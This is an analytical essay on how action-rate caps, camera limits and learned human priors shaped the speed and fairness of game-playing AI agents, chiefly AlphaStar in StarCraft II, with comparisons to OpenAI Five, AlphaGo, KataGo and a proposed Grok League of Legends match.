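DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in its matches against the professionals MaNa and TLO, who averaged 390 and 678. It attributed AlphaStar's lower average partly to learning from human replays. The one-minute cap probably also contributed, since it ruled out averages close to the professionals'.

An agent can have a low average APM and still fight very fast. Suppose a ten-minute game includes six decisive fights of five seconds each. The agent takes all 50 permitted actions in every fight and plays at 150 APM the rest of the time. Its human opponent plays at 300 APM in the fights and 400 APM otherwise.

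| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the six fights | 300 | 150 |
| Actions in the rest of the game | 1,425 | 3,800 |
| Average APM | 173 | 395 |

The human's average action rate is more than twice the agent's, although the agent acts twice as fast in every fight. If a fifth of the human's actions in fights only repeat earlier commands, the agent takes 50 useful actions per fight and the human takes 20.

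AI Impacts found a similar pattern in the second game against MaNa. MaNa had the higher average APM, 270 to AlphaStar's 180, and the higher peak over five seconds, 615 to 495. But he reached his peak early in the game by switching his selection back and forth between his workers and his main building, without giving orders to either. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, as it picked off vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked MaNa's workers.

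Rick Korzekwa, who wrote the AI Impacts article, tried inflating his own APM by issuing as many pointless commands as he could in a game against the built-in opponent. He averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in an ordinary game the same day. He thought he had played about equally well in both.

### How fast people act in fights

Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's five games against MaNa with 15 tournament replays of fast professional players. He looked at each player's busiest five-second stretches and noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time.

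The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside fights but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during them. Some peaks during fights were higher, but those included repeated clicks or orders to buildings at home. Korzekwa found no case where he was confident that a person had exceeded 400 to 450 APM through combat orders alone. One professional won a game without exceeding 215 APM in any fight Korzekwa measured.

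AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM or more in every game against MaNa. Korzekwa counted 14 occasions when it averaged over 400 for five seconds in combat, and six when it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. He saw no repeated clicks in these bursts and concluded that AlphaStar's speed gave it a large enough advantage to substantially affect the match.

Even the highest human APM peaks can be misleading. Serral, a top player at the time, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds in one of the replays, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers, and he had mostly finished fighting by then.

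Korzekwa acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. He isn't an expert player, he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. He also chose players whom other fans considered fast, though that should have raised the human figures. Moderate errors would not close the gap between 200–350 and 500.

### Pietikäinen's criticism

In an early 2019 essay quoted by Boing Boing, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind had said that it prevented the agent from doing what was physically impossible for a person, but Pietikäinen argued that it had failed and most likely knew this. In his view, AlphaStar was probably so fast because it could not unlearn the human habit of "spam clicking", or repeating commands to no purpose.

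A forum post that links to the essay, *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, gives the figures behind the first claim. AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the fastest person could not stay above 500 for more than a second or two. That human limit is too low if it counts every kind of action, since Serral and MaNa both exceeded 600 for at least five seconds, but it is more plausible if it counts only useful actions in a fight.

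Viewers asked how AlphaStar could exceed 1,000 APM under a cap of 600. Vinyals replied that the cap applied to the agent's own actions, not to the game's count, which was higher. If the game counted three actions for every one the agent took, 50 agent actions in five seconds would appear as 1,800 APM. The software could therefore have enforced the cap correctly even when the screen showed more than 1,000 APM.

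This answers the criticism that the cap didn't work, but not that it was too loose. When one of AlphaStar's actions counts as three, it has usually done what takes a person three separate clicks or key presses.

Pietikäinen's third claim would explain why DeepMind set the cap so high. The human games that AlphaStar imitated contain many useless clicks, so it learned to make them too. Under a tight cap, these clicks would have used up actions that the agent needed for useful orders. But under the higher cap, an agent that stopped making useless clicks during fights could use its whole allowance for useful orders.

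Vinyals confirmed part of this. He said that the agents often repeated move orders because they had imitated people, and that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions was therefore well below its APM. He meant this as a defence, but it also supports Pietikäinen's premise. Korzekwa found no such repetition in the combat bursts, which is consistent with the rest of the argument.

However, none of this shows that DeepMind tried a tighter cap and gave up on it. One commenter pointed out easier remedies, such as removing clicks that had no effect on the game from the replays, or penalizing the agent slightly for every click. The version of AlphaStar that later reached Grandmaster had also learned from human replays, but it played under a much tighter cap. Imitation therefore didn't require a loose cap, even if it was the reason for one in the first matches.

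Pietikäinen also judged DeepMind by its own standard, quoting Vinyals's statement that playing at very high APM would make the game useless as a measure of an agent's abilities.

### Whether speed won the first matches

DeepMind concluded in January 2019 that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, large and small, rather than faster clicking. Its evidence included an internal comparison in which an agent with a camera became almost as strong as one without. That comparison varied what the agents could see and did not test different action caps. It also measured strength mainly against other agents, which could act as fast as AlphaStar, so it could not show how much speed helped against people.

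On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note to its chart of action rates, explaining TLO's figure and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players. DeepMind did not change its conclusion about click rate.

A better defence is that speed alone had never been enough. Earlier StarCraft programs could take tens of thousands of actions per minute (APM), and Vinyals and colleagues say none had beaten a professional. In 2019, an organiser of competitions between such programs said he had seen some with 70,000 APM lose to opponents that made better decisions, because good unit control also depends on knowing when to fight, what to shoot and where to retreat.

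So AlphaStar must also have made good decisions. But it may have needed superhuman speed too in order to win. MaNa thought AlphaStar won whenever the armies were about equal, which suggests that its decisions kept the armies even and its unit control then won the fights.

A reader of the AI Impacts article questioned whether clicking speed was the real difference between AlphaStar and human players. He argued that people can click on known spots fast enough to control individual units, but in a real game they are limited by the time it takes to work out what to do. He compared it to speed chess against a strong program, which wins by calculating faster rather than by moving the pieces faster.

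If he is right, AlphaStar's bursts were partly quick thinking, which DeepMind might reasonably want to test. But the cap also affects which kind of thinking is tested. An agent that can make 50 good small decisions in five seconds may win without planning any better than its opponent, while a tighter cap would force it to choose the most important ones.

In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young considered AlphaStar a remarkable achievement and had no real problem with the limits themselves. He objected less to the unequal conditions than to DeepMind's descriptions of them, which made AlphaStar sound as if it had played with human-like speed and perception.

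That objection is well founded. Professionals do reach 600 APM over five seconds, but mostly by repeating commands outside fights. A cap on total actions let AlphaStar use the same rate for precise orders in the middle of a battle. This doesn't show that DeepMind meant to deceive anyone, because it could have based the caps on human statistics in good faith.

### The revised cap

The version of AlphaStar that played on Battle.net could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. Software that Vinyals and colleagues call a monitoring layer sat between the network and the game and enforced this limit, so the agent could not learn a way around it.

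Vinyals said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that AlphaStar also had caps over longer windows, to keep its average action rate reasonable. He said the rate never spiked to a level his team considered statistically too high compared with good players.

The new limit was less than half of the 50 actions that the earlier agents could take in five seconds. The two numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the earlier caps apparently counted repeated actions as well. Leaving out duplicates also reduces the problem that Pietikäinen described, because an agent can repeat a click without using up more of its limit. Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether they chose the rule for this reason.

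AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions every five seconds works out to 264 a minute, but its APM could be higher because the game may count one of those actions as several. Suppose AlphaStar uses its 22 actions to give separate orders to 22 units. If the game counts each order as a selection and a command, it records 44 actions in five seconds, or 528 APM. If it counts three actions per order, the figure is 792. Repeated commands, which don't count toward the cap, would raise it further.

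AlphaStar's measured action rate also depends on the length of the measurement. The five-second rule lets it take all 22 actions in the first second and none in the next four. Its rate over that first second would be 1,320 actions a minute, even if the game counted each action only once. The additional caps that Vinyals mentioned could keep the rate over a full minute below 264.

### Effective actions on Battle.net

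Because APM is a poor guide, Vinyals and colleagues also compared EPM, which leaves out redundant commands. The 99.9th percentile in the table is the rate a player exceeded in only one of every thousand measurements.

| Race | Player | Mean EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
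| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

On average, AlphaStar acted 3% to 13% faster than human players, but its peak rates were much lower. At the 99.9th percentile, it was 27% slower than humans with Terran, 32% slower with Protoss and 48% slower with Zerg. Its maximum rate with Zerg was about a fifth of the human maximum.

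The human maximum of 4,166 effective actions a minute amounts to 69 a second, which is faster than anyone can press keys. Korzekwa notes that a held key can repeat a command more than 100 times a second if a player changes the computer's settings. Zerg players often turn many larvae into soldiers at once, and each repeated command then produces a new unit, so the game may count every repetition as effective. The 99.9th percentile for human Zerg players, 21 actions a second, may have the same cause.

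The table therefore shares some of the January chart's weakness. It counts effective actions, so it excludes much of the padding that made MaNa and TLO look fast. But it combines fights with work at the base, where people reach their highest rates, so AlphaStar could have had lower peaks than people overall and still acted faster in battle.

AlphaStar's 99.9th-percentile APM ranged from 487 to 655, well above the 200 to 350 APM that Korzekwa found in human fights. The figures measure different things, possibly over different lengths of time, so the gap is only a reason to doubt that the cap was fair. The published figures also don't show whether AlphaStar reached its peaks while fighting.

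There is some evidence that it didn't. Before DeepMind published its results, Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar on Battle.net. The suspected AlphaStar never went above 380 APM, and its peaks did not come in combat. He hadn't studied these replays as closely as the games against MaNa, and nobody had confirmed that the opponent was AlphaStar.

Korzekwa also pointed out that DeepMind had a practical reason to choose a realistic cap, since inhuman speed would have revealed that its anonymous agent was an AI.

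The revised cap appears fairer than the first. It let AlphaStar take fewer than half as many actions in a burst, and AlphaStar no longer had the clear advantage in peak rate of effective actions that DeepMind had acknowledged in January. Showing that it was no faster than people in fights, where speed matters most, would require a comparison of fights alone.

### What the camera changed

The January agents had no camera to move, but DeepMind argued that they had an implicit focus of attention, because they switched between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as TLO and MaNa did. But the agents needed no extra action to switch, while a person has to move the camera or click on the overview map, and can't watch one battle while giving detailed orders in another.

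Invisible units in StarCraft II leave a faint shimmer that an attentive player can notice on the screen. Vinyals said DeepMind had given the January agents a signal for this shimmer. Without a camera, an agent could receive the signal from anywhere its units could see, while a person would have to be looking at that part of the map.

The final AlphaStar received only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside its camera view. Invisible units appeared in its list of units only if they were inside the view. Some actions, such as constructing a building, could target only locations inside the view.

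The camera made the action cap stricter because moving the camera is itself an action. Suppose AlphaStar fights on three fronts and looks at each twice in five seconds. If camera movements count towards the cap, it uses six of its 22 actions to move the camera and has 16 left for orders. The January agents could have used all 50 of their actions for orders.

AlphaStar could still target places outside the camera view with some of its orders. It chose locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points that covered the whole map, so it could target distant places more accurately than a person using the small overview map, but places on the screen less accurately than a person with a mouse.

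### TLO's approval and the remaining objections

DeepMind said the Battle.net games took place under "professionally approved conditions". The published approval came from TLO, in a statement printed in the paper by Vinyals and colleagues. TLO wrote that the new limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the version in the January show. He called its control excellent and precise, but said it "doesn't feel superhuman" and that a person could theoretically reach the same level. He thought AlphaStar was better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that overall it felt very fair.

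TLO was in a good position to judge, because he had lost to the earlier version. But he was also a consultant to the project and a co-author of the paper, and had helped design the conditions he was approving.

DeepMind had also consulted him about the January caps, which turned out to be too loose. His later judgement deserves more weight because he based it on how it felt to play against the finished agent. Korzekwa had found it hard to work out a fair cap himself, and had expected this kind of feedback to produce a better one than choosing a number in advance.

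Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted idea of fairness in matches of this kind. They also say AlphaStar's actions are hard to compare with human ones, because a computer can precisely carry out a different action at every step.

The strongest remaining objection is that neither version of the cap accounted for precision. AlphaStar picks a unit directly from a list, so it never clicks on the wrong one in a crowded battle. Suppose a person gives 20 orders in a fight, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the intended unit. On average two go wrong, and the chance that all 20 are right is 12%. With the same number of actions, AlphaStar would get all 20 orders to the intended units.

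Several people suggested adding errors to AlphaStar's actions. One proposal would have made actions less accurate the faster they followed one another, so an order given 100 milliseconds after the last might miss. This would have made rapid control riskier, as it is for people. Others preferred to lower the cap further, which is simpler but leaves each action perfectly accurate.

The freedom to select units anywhere is harder to assess. People do this with control groups, sets of units they assign to a key in advance. Lowko, a Dutch player and streamer, watched the replay of a match against a suspected AlphaStar and found that it had used no control groups. Korzekwa knew of nobody else who played that way at a high level.

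Vinyals and colleagues say that the agent doesn't seem to exploit its extra abilities in selecting and targeting, and they credit the human prior, its learned tendency to behave like human players. This is plausible because the human replays contain only selections that people made. However, as evidence they cite only TLO's statement, which doesn't mention selection. In the replay that Lowko watched, AlphaStar seems to have relied on direct selection throughout, but the replay can't show how much of an advantage this gave the agent.

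## What happened when the limits were changed

AlphaStar played all its final Battle.net games under the same cap, so the replays can't show how much its strength depended on speed. Vinyals and colleagues tested this separately with seven settings of the cap, from no actions to no limit.

### Seven caps

The experiment used only Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map, Kairos Junction, and had no exploiters. The agents played half their games in self-play and half against frozen opponents, facing the harder ones more often. Training stopped after 10¹⁰ steps.

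Each rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed group of opponents. The group included the agents trained to follow the 17 test strategies, as well as the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from the full Protoss league.

Vinyals and colleagues convert a rating difference *d* into a chance of winning with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*/400)), which they treat as approximately equal to Φ(*d*/400). The last two columns show the results of both formulas. The second column assumes the percentages apply to the standard limit of 22 actions in five seconds.

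| Cap relative to the standard | Actions allowed in five seconds | Rating | Standard agent's chance of beating this one, first formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 73% | 84% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 58% | 62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 58% | 63% |
| No cap | No limit | 1,392 | 59% | 64% |

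The two formulas' results diverge considerably for large differences, so the win rates are only rough. The first formula gives a player that never acts a 2% chance of beating the standard agent, which is clearly too high.

Halving the cap made no measurable difference to the agent's rating. The gap was only 4 points, and chance alone would typically shift a rating based on 11,000 games by at least 5 to 8. Tighter caps lowered the rating much more, by 121 points at a quarter of the standard cap and 395 at a tenth.

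The agent with a tenth of the standard cap, about 26 actions a minute, still played surprisingly well. Its rating was well above those of the agent that had only imitated people (936) and the game's "elite" computer opponent (603). One action can give an order to many units at once, so a slow agent can still direct a whole army, though it can't control many units separately in a fight.

Loosening the cap also made the agent weaker. It lost 129 points when the cap was doubled and 148 when it was removed, about as many as it lost when trained without strategies taken from human games. The test opponents were trained under the standard cap. If they also played under it, the uncapped agent did worse than the standard agent despite being able to act faster than its opponents.

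Vinyals and colleagues report only one rating for each cap. Two training runs with the same cap might end with different ratings, and the number of test games does not indicate how large that difference would be. But the agents with the two loosest caps both lost more than 100 points, so bad luck in a single run is a less likely explanation.

### Why more speed might hurt

Looser action limits made AlphaStar perform worse, which Vinyals and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the agent may have spent more effort refining its micro (its control of individual units) than learning varied strategies.

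Another passage in their paper helps explain how this could happen. An agent that has learned to use ground units well will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, which it hasn't learned to control. Training therefore discourages the switch, even if aircraft would eventually be better. A looser cap could strengthen this effect by letting the agent get more out of the ground units it already controlled well, so early attempts to use aircraft would look even worse by comparison.

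The lack of exploiters would have made the problem worse, because the agents trained only against main agents, which may have had the same narrow habits. The test opponents included specialists in cannon rushes and early flying units, and a limited range of strategies would be a serious weakness against them.

Taking more actions could also have made learning harder. StarCraft II runs at 22.4 steps per second, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of learning from recorded games, notes that acting at every step would make games extremely long and difficult to learn from. A ten-minute game has 13,440 steps, while the standard cap allows at most 2,640 non-duplicate actions in that time. An agent that acted at every step would have about five times as many actions to learn from, but still only one win or loss by which to judge them. *At Human Speed* (2018), which studies agents with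 human-like delays, similarly says that an agent that could choose not to act might learn more effectively, because there would be fewer actions to reinforce.

A third possibility is that the faster agents trained on fewer games. All the agents had the same number of training steps. If the uncapped agent acted twice as often, it would have used twice as many steps per game and played half as many games. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how often it acted, so it's unclear how much this mattered.

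The human prior probably limited how much the agents used their extra freedom, which may be why removing the cap was only slightly worse than doubling it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test the explanation based on micro by having the standard and uncapped agents fight each other with equal armies, then counting how many of the 17 test strategies each can beat in full games. If Vinyals and colleagues are right, the uncapped agent should win more of the battles but beat fewer of the strategies.

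Training both agents for the same number of games, instead of the same number of steps, would test whether the uncapped agent had too little practice. Another test would be to train an agent under the standard cap and remove the cap only for the test games. If its rating stayed at 1,540 or rose, the uncapped agent's lower rating would have to come from training, not from the extra speed itself.

Vinyals and colleagues ran a similar test on the agent that had learned only from replays. It played against itself under limits from zero to twice the standard cap, without further training. They concluded that the standard limit didn't affect its performance. This is unsurprising, because the agent had learned its pace from people and would rarely have needed more actions than the cap allowed. The test suggests that the cap didn't severely handicap an agent playing at human speed, but it provides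 less evidence about agents that had learned through reinforcement learning to use extra speed.

The experiment shows that looser caps hurt performance in a short training run without exploiters. It doesn't show that an uncapped agent would have stayed weaker. At the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report for their training system, 10¹⁰ steps take about 2.3 days. The full agents trained for 44 days, about 19 times as long. An agent with more to learn could be behind after two days and ahead after forty, especially if exploiters forced it to broaden its strategy.

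### What the experiment means for fairness

The result doesn't settle the dispute about the January matches, because the experiment, like DeepMind's January comparison, measured strength against other programs. It can't show how much a looser cap helped against people, even though twice the standard cap, 44 actions in five seconds, is close to the 50 that the January agents could take. The two caps also counted actions differently.

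The results for tighter caps are more useful to DeepMind's critics. If the full agents had responded in the same way, DeepMind could have halved the Battle.net cap with almost no loss in playing strength and removed much of the doubt about whether the cap was fair. They might not have, though. Half of the standard cap was enough against early league agents in Protoss-versus-Protoss games, but Grandmaster players might have punished the slower agent, and the experiment didn't cover Terran or Zerg.

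The ratings also don't show how the caps affected aggression. If the uncapped agents did concentrate on micro, they might have fought more often, but Vinyals and colleagues measured only the agents' strength.

### The cost of the camera

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the camera on agents that had learned only by imitation. Against the game's elite computer opponent, the agent with a camera won 87% of its games and the agent without one won 96%.

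The comparison doesn't show whether the agent lost more from seeing less or from spending actions on looking around.

The 9-point gap also doesn't show how much the camera weakened the final AlphaStar, which could learn to use it better over 44 days of reinforcement learning. In DeepMind's January comparison, the camera weakened a trained agent only slightly, which suggests that the gap may be largely limited to inexperienced agents.

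### Limits in other StarCraft II agents

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*, published in March 2019, describes a much slower agent that made one decision every two seconds, or 30 a minute. The agent beat a novice 5–0 and a player from Gold, the third of the game's seven main leagues, 4–1.

The agent chose only macro-actions, which are broader commands than individual clicks, while its opponents could also control their units in detail. However, both players had agreed not to use blocking tactics, a common defence against early attacks in which players, for example, close the entrance to their base with buildings, because the agent had never met these tactics in training. The result shows that an agent can beat weaker players without fast control, but it is poor evidence that slow attacks would succeed against players who could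 defend freely.

*TStarBot-X* (2020) reports a test closer to AlphaStar's. During 57 days of league training, its developers invited four players ranked Master or Grandmaster to play against their agents. Like AlphaStar, the agents chose how long to wait between actions. Computation and lag added 134 milliseconds on average, or 179 milliseconds when the player connected remotely, compared with about 110 milliseconds for AlphaStar.

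The remote connection therefore slowed the agent's reactions by 45 milliseconds, about one step of the game. Although the difference is small, a published reaction time should include the connection used in the match, because two players could face the same agent over different connections and get different reaction times.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* also limits how many actions its agents can take per second, but lets them repeat some actions up to four times in one game step, to match what people can do by hitting a key very quickly. A limit on decisions therefore doesn't directly limit the number of commands that reach the game.

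### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a planned model from his AI company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, Musk would hold Grok to human-like limits. It would have to watch the monitor through a camera, see no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and react and click "no faster than human".

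T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, replied, "We are ready. Are you?" Sheep Esports (2025) reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's developer, Riot Games, also answered Musk with "Let's Discuss".

The first condition was stricter than anything OpenAI Five or AlphaStar had faced, because both agents received their information directly from the game, while Grok would have to work it out from the picture. But 20/20 vision describes how sharply a person sees what they are looking at, which is only a small part of the screen at any moment. A camera that captured the whole screen that sharply would still have an advantage.

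The second condition was too vague to enforce. DeepMind had also based its January caps on human statistics, but AlphaStar still acted faster in fights than people normally do. A usable rule would have to specify the time window for measuring the click rate, whether repeated clicks counted, which human players set the standard, and how accurate the clicks could be.

In a television discussion reported by NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, warned that an unrestricted Grok would be extremely dangerous for T1. The team's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said the two sides would limit reaction speed. He thought a match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every ability instantly, and that judgement and positioning should decide it.

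xAI seems to have worked on the game. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider investigation in which people familiar with the company described a "war room" dedicated to teaching Grok to play League of Legends. That doesn't show how well it played, or whether it did so under Musk's conditions.

The match does not appear to have taken place by early November 2026. Grok 5 had been due in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025). In April, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that nobody had confirmed a date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that on 10 November Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model, which he expected to surpass an Anthropic rival within "2 or 3 months". On that schedule, Grok 5 might not be ready until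 after the year he had set for the match.

Znews' *T1 kết thúc 3 năm thống trị Liên Minh Huyền Thoại* (2026) reports that T1 lost to Bilibili Gaming in the world championship semi-final on 9 November, ending its run of three consecutive titles. Grok would therefore need a different opponent if Musk still wanted to play the reigning world champions.

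## Whether the agents held back more than winning required

An agent shows restraint when it passes up speed, force or risk that it could have used without lowering its chance of winning. OpenAI Five avoided fights when it was behind, but turning down a bad fight is just good play. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map and seems to have made little special use of this, which does not by itself show restraint either.

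### Three tests of restraint

An agent that holds back should differ from one that simply plays to win in ways researchers could check:

- It should leave some of its permitted actions unused, even in fights, where they would be useful.
- It should sometimes avoid a risk, or spare the enemy some damage, when this does nothing for its chance of winning.
- It should stay moderate when its developers raise or remove a limit.

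An agent can appear to pass any of these tests without showing restraint. The actions it didn't use may not have helped it win, and it may have been too cautious because it misjudged a danger. An agent trained under a cap may keep the same pace at first after the cap is removed, so a fair test would continue training it until its play stopped changing.

### AlphaStar and its cap

On Battle.net, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute under a cap of 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. It used 69% to 80% of this allowance if the game counted each of its actions once, but only 35% to 40% if the game counted each one twice. Vinyals and colleagues say that converting between the game's count and AlphaStar's own is not simple, so the averages don't show how much of the allowance AlphaStar left unused.

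An average would be weak evidence because every player has quiet moments. AlphaStar's peaks are more relevant, and they were well below the human ones, but the cap may have caused this. An agent that always used its full allowance in fights could have had the same low peaks as one that stayed below the limit by itself.

We lack a count of how many of its 22 allowed actions AlphaStar took in each five-second stretch of fighting. If it usually took 21 or 22, the cap limited its pace, but if it usually took 12, something else did. Counting blocked actions would be less useful, since an agent trained under the cap could learn to stop just short of it.

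The experiment with different caps came closest to testing what AlphaStar did without a limit. Vinyals and his team published the ratings of the agents with looser caps, but not how fast those agents acted. The agents were rated more than 100 points below the standard agent. If they had acted at the same pace as the standard agent, they should have played about as well. Unless the gap was chance variation between training runs, the extra freedom changed how they played.

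The January 2019 agents are a rougher comparison because they differed from the final AlphaStar in more than their looser cap. They had also learned from human replays, but they fought faster than people normally do, so learning from people didn't by itself keep AlphaStar to a human pace.

There is less evidence about needless caution. In MaNa's live game, the AlphaStar prototype repeatedly brought its whole army home to deal with one transport, which helped MaNa win. This was more caution than winning required, but it was probably a mistake.

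AlphaStar's value function, the part of the network that estimates the expected result, could help settle this. Vinyals and colleagues used it only in training, where it also received the opponent's observations. A replay contains both sides' information, so DeepMind could run the value function on the recorded game. If the estimate rose whenever the army turned back, the agent had misjudged the danger. If it fell, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in habits learned from people. DeepMind has not published such an analysis, or any count of how often AlphaStar spared units it could have destroyed at no risk.

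### Moderation copied from people

Vinyals and colleagues say the human prior explains why AlphaStar apparently failed to exploit its freer selection of units. The replay without control groups casts some doubt on whether AlphaStar did hold back, but the mechanism they describe is real.

The imitator learned to predict each part of a human action, including which units carry it out and the wait before the next action. The penalty for departing from the imitator's action probabilities used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one common form it is

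Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the agent's probability for an action, *q* is the imitator's, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The divergence is zero if the two networks agree. It becomes large if the agent often does something that the imitator almost never does.

A simplified example with a single decision shows the effect. Suppose that in 0.1% of cases the imitator makes a selection that is impractical for people, and otherwise makes an ordinary one. The agent maximises its expected result, on AlphaStar's scale from −1 to +1, minus *w* times the divergence. The best probability for each selection is proportional to *q* × *e*^(*A*/*w*), where *q* is the imitator's probability of making that selection and *A* is the expected result of making it. The table uses *w* = 0.01, a value chosen for illustration.

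| Increase in the chance of winning from the unusual selection | How often the agent should use it without the penalty | How often it should use it with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any frequency is equally good | 0.1% |
| 1 percentage point | Always | 0.7% |
| 2.5 percentage points | Always | 13% |
| 5 percentage points | Always | 96% |

Under the penalty, the agents therefore leave small advantages mostly unused but still use large ones. Superhuman speed in a decisive battle may be a large advantage, which could be why human data did not prevent it in the January matches.

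AlphaStar inherited this kind of restraint from its data. The penalty depends only on what the imitator would do, and applies even when a different action would win more often. People rarely give orders to scattered units because doing so is awkward with a mouse and keyboard. AlphaStar's training reproduced this habit even though AlphaStar didn't have the same physical limit. If the replays had come from players with a better interface, the same penalty would have encouraged AlphaStar to select units as those players did.

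DeepMind also used the penalty to keep AlphaStar exploring a wide range of human strategies. The penalty made the agent much stronger. In the small experiment with one map and one race, an agent that started from the imitator reached a rating of 1,400 when trained with the penalty and 1,020 without it. AlphaStar's restraint was therefore partly a side effect of a method that helped it win, even if the method also discouraged some useful actions.

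AlphaStar learned from people how to choose the wait before its next action, so the human prior may also have slowed its pace. Its low peaks could therefore come from the cap, the prior or both, and neither cause requires AlphaStar to have learned from winning to hold back.

Researchers could test whether the penalty held the agent back by removing it late in training while keeping the cap. If unusual selections and fast bursts became more common, the penalty had been suppressing them. If nothing changed, these actions may have been of little use, or the agent may have tried them too rarely to learn how to use them. DeepMind trained agents without the penalty but published only their ratings.

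### OpenAI Five's caution

OpenAI Five had no human prior of this kind, so its caution must have come from something else. The June 2018 version also acted about a third as often as the later limit on decisions allowed. But a Dota 2 hero keeps walking or attacking until it receives a new order, and repeating the order usually achieves nothing. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the unused actions would have helped.

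OpenAI Five never learned to use frame-exact timing, although it could have been useful. This doesn't count as holding back, because an agent can only hold back a skill it has.

The likely reason is that delays were harmful while the agent was still a beginner. Choosing at random among delays of zero to three frames made its actions 1.5 frames (50 milliseconds) later on average. Acting at once was usually better until the agent could recognise the few moments when waiting helps. Training would have made a delay of zero more probable, so the agent would have tried the other delays less and less. Berner and colleagues describe the same problem with other newly added actions. The agent sometimes learned quickly never to take a new action, so it never found the few situations where the action was useful.

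OpenAI Five's caution in fights served its reward, although it looks more like a choice. When the agent was behind, a fight would probably have left it further behind, and gathering gold gave it time to recover. The developers also penalized death and lost health. Using abilities carried a penalty too, because a hero gained or lost up to 0.75 in reward as its mana rose or fell. A spell that used a fifth of a hero's mana lowered its reward by 0.15, which is the reward for gaining 25 gold. The hero regained this reward as its mana returned, so the penalty mainly discouraged spells with no early benefit.

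In other respects OpenAI Five held back less than human players do. It used up items and abilities with long cooldowns sooner, and it bought dead heroes back into the game early. These habits may have been good or bad play.

The small agent that OpenAI trained only on wins and losses could show how much of the caution came from the written penalties. That agent lost no reward for dying unless the death led to a loss. If its heroes still retreated when badly hurt, they had learned this from winning and losing. Berner and colleagues don't report how often its heroes retreated or died.

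OpenAI also never published a test of how the agent played with a limit lifted. It slowed the agent's reactions in 2018, but did not report training the final version further with faster reactions.

### How AlphaGo gave up points

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how an agent that plays only to win can look moderate. Go players compete to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins, whether by half a point or by fifty. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that programs of AlphaGo's type maximise their chance of winning without any information about the score difference. As a result, they choose weaker moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin.

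Suppose the chance of winning is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)), where *d* is the expected final lead in points and *β* is higher when the rest of the game is more predictable. With *β* = 1, the cost of giving up three points depends heavily on the position:

| Position | Chance of winning | Chance after giving up three points |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 5% |
| Ahead by 10 points | 99.995% | 99.91% |

In the even position, the three points change the chance of winning by 45 percentage points. With a 10-point lead, they change it by less than 0.1 percentage points, which can easily be smaller than the error in the program's own estimates. *SAI* (2019), a later paper on the same approach, also says that when the chance of winning is very high or very low, the estimate can't distinguish the best moves from worse ones.

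Giving up points can also make the win safer. If a quiet move gives up three points but raises *β* from 1 to 1.5, the program's chance of winning rises from 99.995% to 99.997%. The quiet move may look generous to a human opponent, even though it is the better move for the program.

A program that gives up points because they don't affect its chance of winning fits the definition of restraint given above, since it could have taken them without lowering that chance. But it gives them up because its goal doesn't count them, and its play changes when developers change the goal. SAI can aim to win by a chosen number of points by evaluating positions as if it had that many fewer. If the target is 10 points, a program that is 10 points ahead treats the position as even, and losing three points becomes a serious mistake again.

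KataGo, another Go program, adds a reward for the score to its search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that this makes the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. The extra reward levels off for large margins, so KataGo favours simple, likely gains over huge but improbable ones. If the score were the only reward, a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

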